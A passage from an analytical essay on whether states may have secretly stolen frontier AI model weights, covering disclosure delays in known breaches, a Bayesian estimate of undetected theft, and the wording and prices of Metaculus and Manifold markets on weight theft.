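| Ding's uploads | May 2022 | March 2024, with his indictment | About 22 months |
| Break-in at OpenAI | 2023 | 2024 | Somewhere under two years |
| Recorder at OpenAI | About 28 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | About 15 days |
| Second Fireworks breach | 24 October 2026 | By 9 November 2026 | At most 16 days |

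These delays are shorter than typical ones because the table can include only cases that became public. A theft that stayed hidden for 13 years would lengthen the average a great deal. None of the four cases began as a known operation by an intelligence service. An employee found the recorder because it was a physical object in a room, and the Fireworks intruders drew attention by running their own software on its machines. A patient intelligence service copying a file slowly would try to avoid being noticed in either way. RAND found that most intrusions by the most persistent attackers go undiscovered for years, which suggests that Ding's 22 months is a better guide than the two weeks at the bottom of the table.

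If half of all thefts of weights eventually become public, and those that do take 22 months, then a theft in January 2026 would still be secret in December 2026. The lack of publicly known thefts at that point would be no evidence either way about whether it had happened. A theft in January 2024 would have had a 50% chance of becoming public by then.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent chance that a state stole a frontier company's closed weights before February 2025, 22 months before December 2026. In 100 imagined histories, 20 contain a theft, and ten of those thefts are still secret. No theft is publicly known in those ten histories or in the 80 without a theft. Ten of these 90 histories contain a theft, so the analyst's estimate falls from 20 to about 11 per cent. The table gives results under other assumptions, starting from 20 per cent for each period.

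| Assumption about disclosure | Chance of a theft before February 2025 | Chance of a theft since then |
|---|---|---|
| Half of thefts become public, all after 22 months | 11% | 20% |
| Half become public: half of those within a month, the rest after 22 months | 11% | 16% |
| One in ten becomes public, with the same mix of delays | 18% | 19% |

If a theft is very unlikely ever to become public, the lack of reported thefts is almost no evidence about whether one happened, either before 2025 or since. If disclosure is fairly common but slow, the lack of reports is evidence mainly about the years before 2025, which Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo's team considered the least worthwhile time for a theft.

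The same delay affects when anyone can fairly judge the predictions. If leaks of secrets take 22 months to surface, those from Aschenbrenner's window would come out between April 2027 and April 2028. If China stole a leading model in February 2027, as AI 2027 describes, the public might not hear of it until December 2028. Dean expected the American government to find out within a month, but it could keep the theft secret, so at the end of 2027 the scenario might look wrong to everyone outside the intelligence agencies even if it had been right.

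The lack of public reports of attempts to steal model weights would be stronger evidence if companies had to report such attempts to an outside body. The answers to Ro Khanna's letters would partly fill that gap if he publishes them.

### What the prediction markets say

Forecasting websites have published probabilities for the theft of model weights. Metaculus publishes the median of its users' estimates. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the price of a bet represents the probability of the event.

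Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier AI lab…* covers any theft or leak of such weights before 2030. In late December 2024 the median of six forecasts was 65 per cent. The question does not mention states, so an employee who posted a company's weights online out of mischief would seem to satisfy it, as the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models would have done had it existed then. A forecaster could therefore give 65 per cent while thinking a state theft unlikely. With so few forecasters, one or two newcomers could also move the median a long way.

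The Manifold market on company announcements covers the period up to the end of 2026. It resolves yes if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses that it suffered a cyberattack after the market opened and that it believes the attackers stole the weights of at least one proprietary model. On 9 May 2026 the market stood at 41 per cent, apparently with 36 traders. The attacker can be anyone, including a criminal gang, but the company itself must disclose the theft. A newspaper report or an accusation by the FBI would not be enough.

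Comments by automated traders show that the market price meant little. One trader moved it from about 43 to under 40 per cent with a bet of just 78 units of play money against an announcement. It put the chance of an announcement at 18 per cent. Another put it at about 25 per cent, partly because AI 2027's security forecast placed the theft in 2027. The market is therefore not separate evidence about AI 2027, since the forecast had already influenced the trading.

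The May price implied a 41 per cent chance of an announcement in the 236 days from 9 May to the end of the year. If an announcement was equally likely in every week, the chance for the last four weeks alone would be about 6 per cent. If there is no announcement before New Year, the market will pay out "no", however many thefts companies never noticed or never announced.

Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* runs to the start of 2030 and has much stricter rules. The thief must be connected to Russia, and authoritative sources must consider the attack sophisticated. The victim must have had more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the stolen model must have taken more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Stealing an unfinished model counts if the company had done at least 70 per cent of the training, but stealing only code or designs does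 not.

An authoritative source must also publicly attribute the theft to Russian actors. A Western intelligence agency or the victim's own government is enough. A statement from the victim or a report by a large security company needs support from a major news outlet. Investigative journalists are enough on their own if they have several independent sources, technical details and people speaking on the record. A denial by the victim counts heavily against a "yes".

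The price stood at 50 per cent on 16 December 2025, apparently set by three traders who had bet a total of 107 units of play money. A market would also show 50 per cent if nobody had given it much thought. This is implausibly high as a considered estimate, because the rules require a public accusation in time. Even if Russia were certain to steal a model, at least half of such thefts would have to lead to a timely public accusation for 50 per cent to be right, which does not fit the secrecy that RAND's experts described.

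The theft and the accusation must both happen before 1 January 2030. With a delay like the one in Ding's case, Russia would have to steal the model by about March 2028 for the market to pay out, so the question covers nearly two years less than its title suggests. The price combines the chances that Russia wants a model, that it succeeds in stealing one, and that someone with authority finds out and says so in time. It falls if Western investigators get slower, even if Russian spying does not change.
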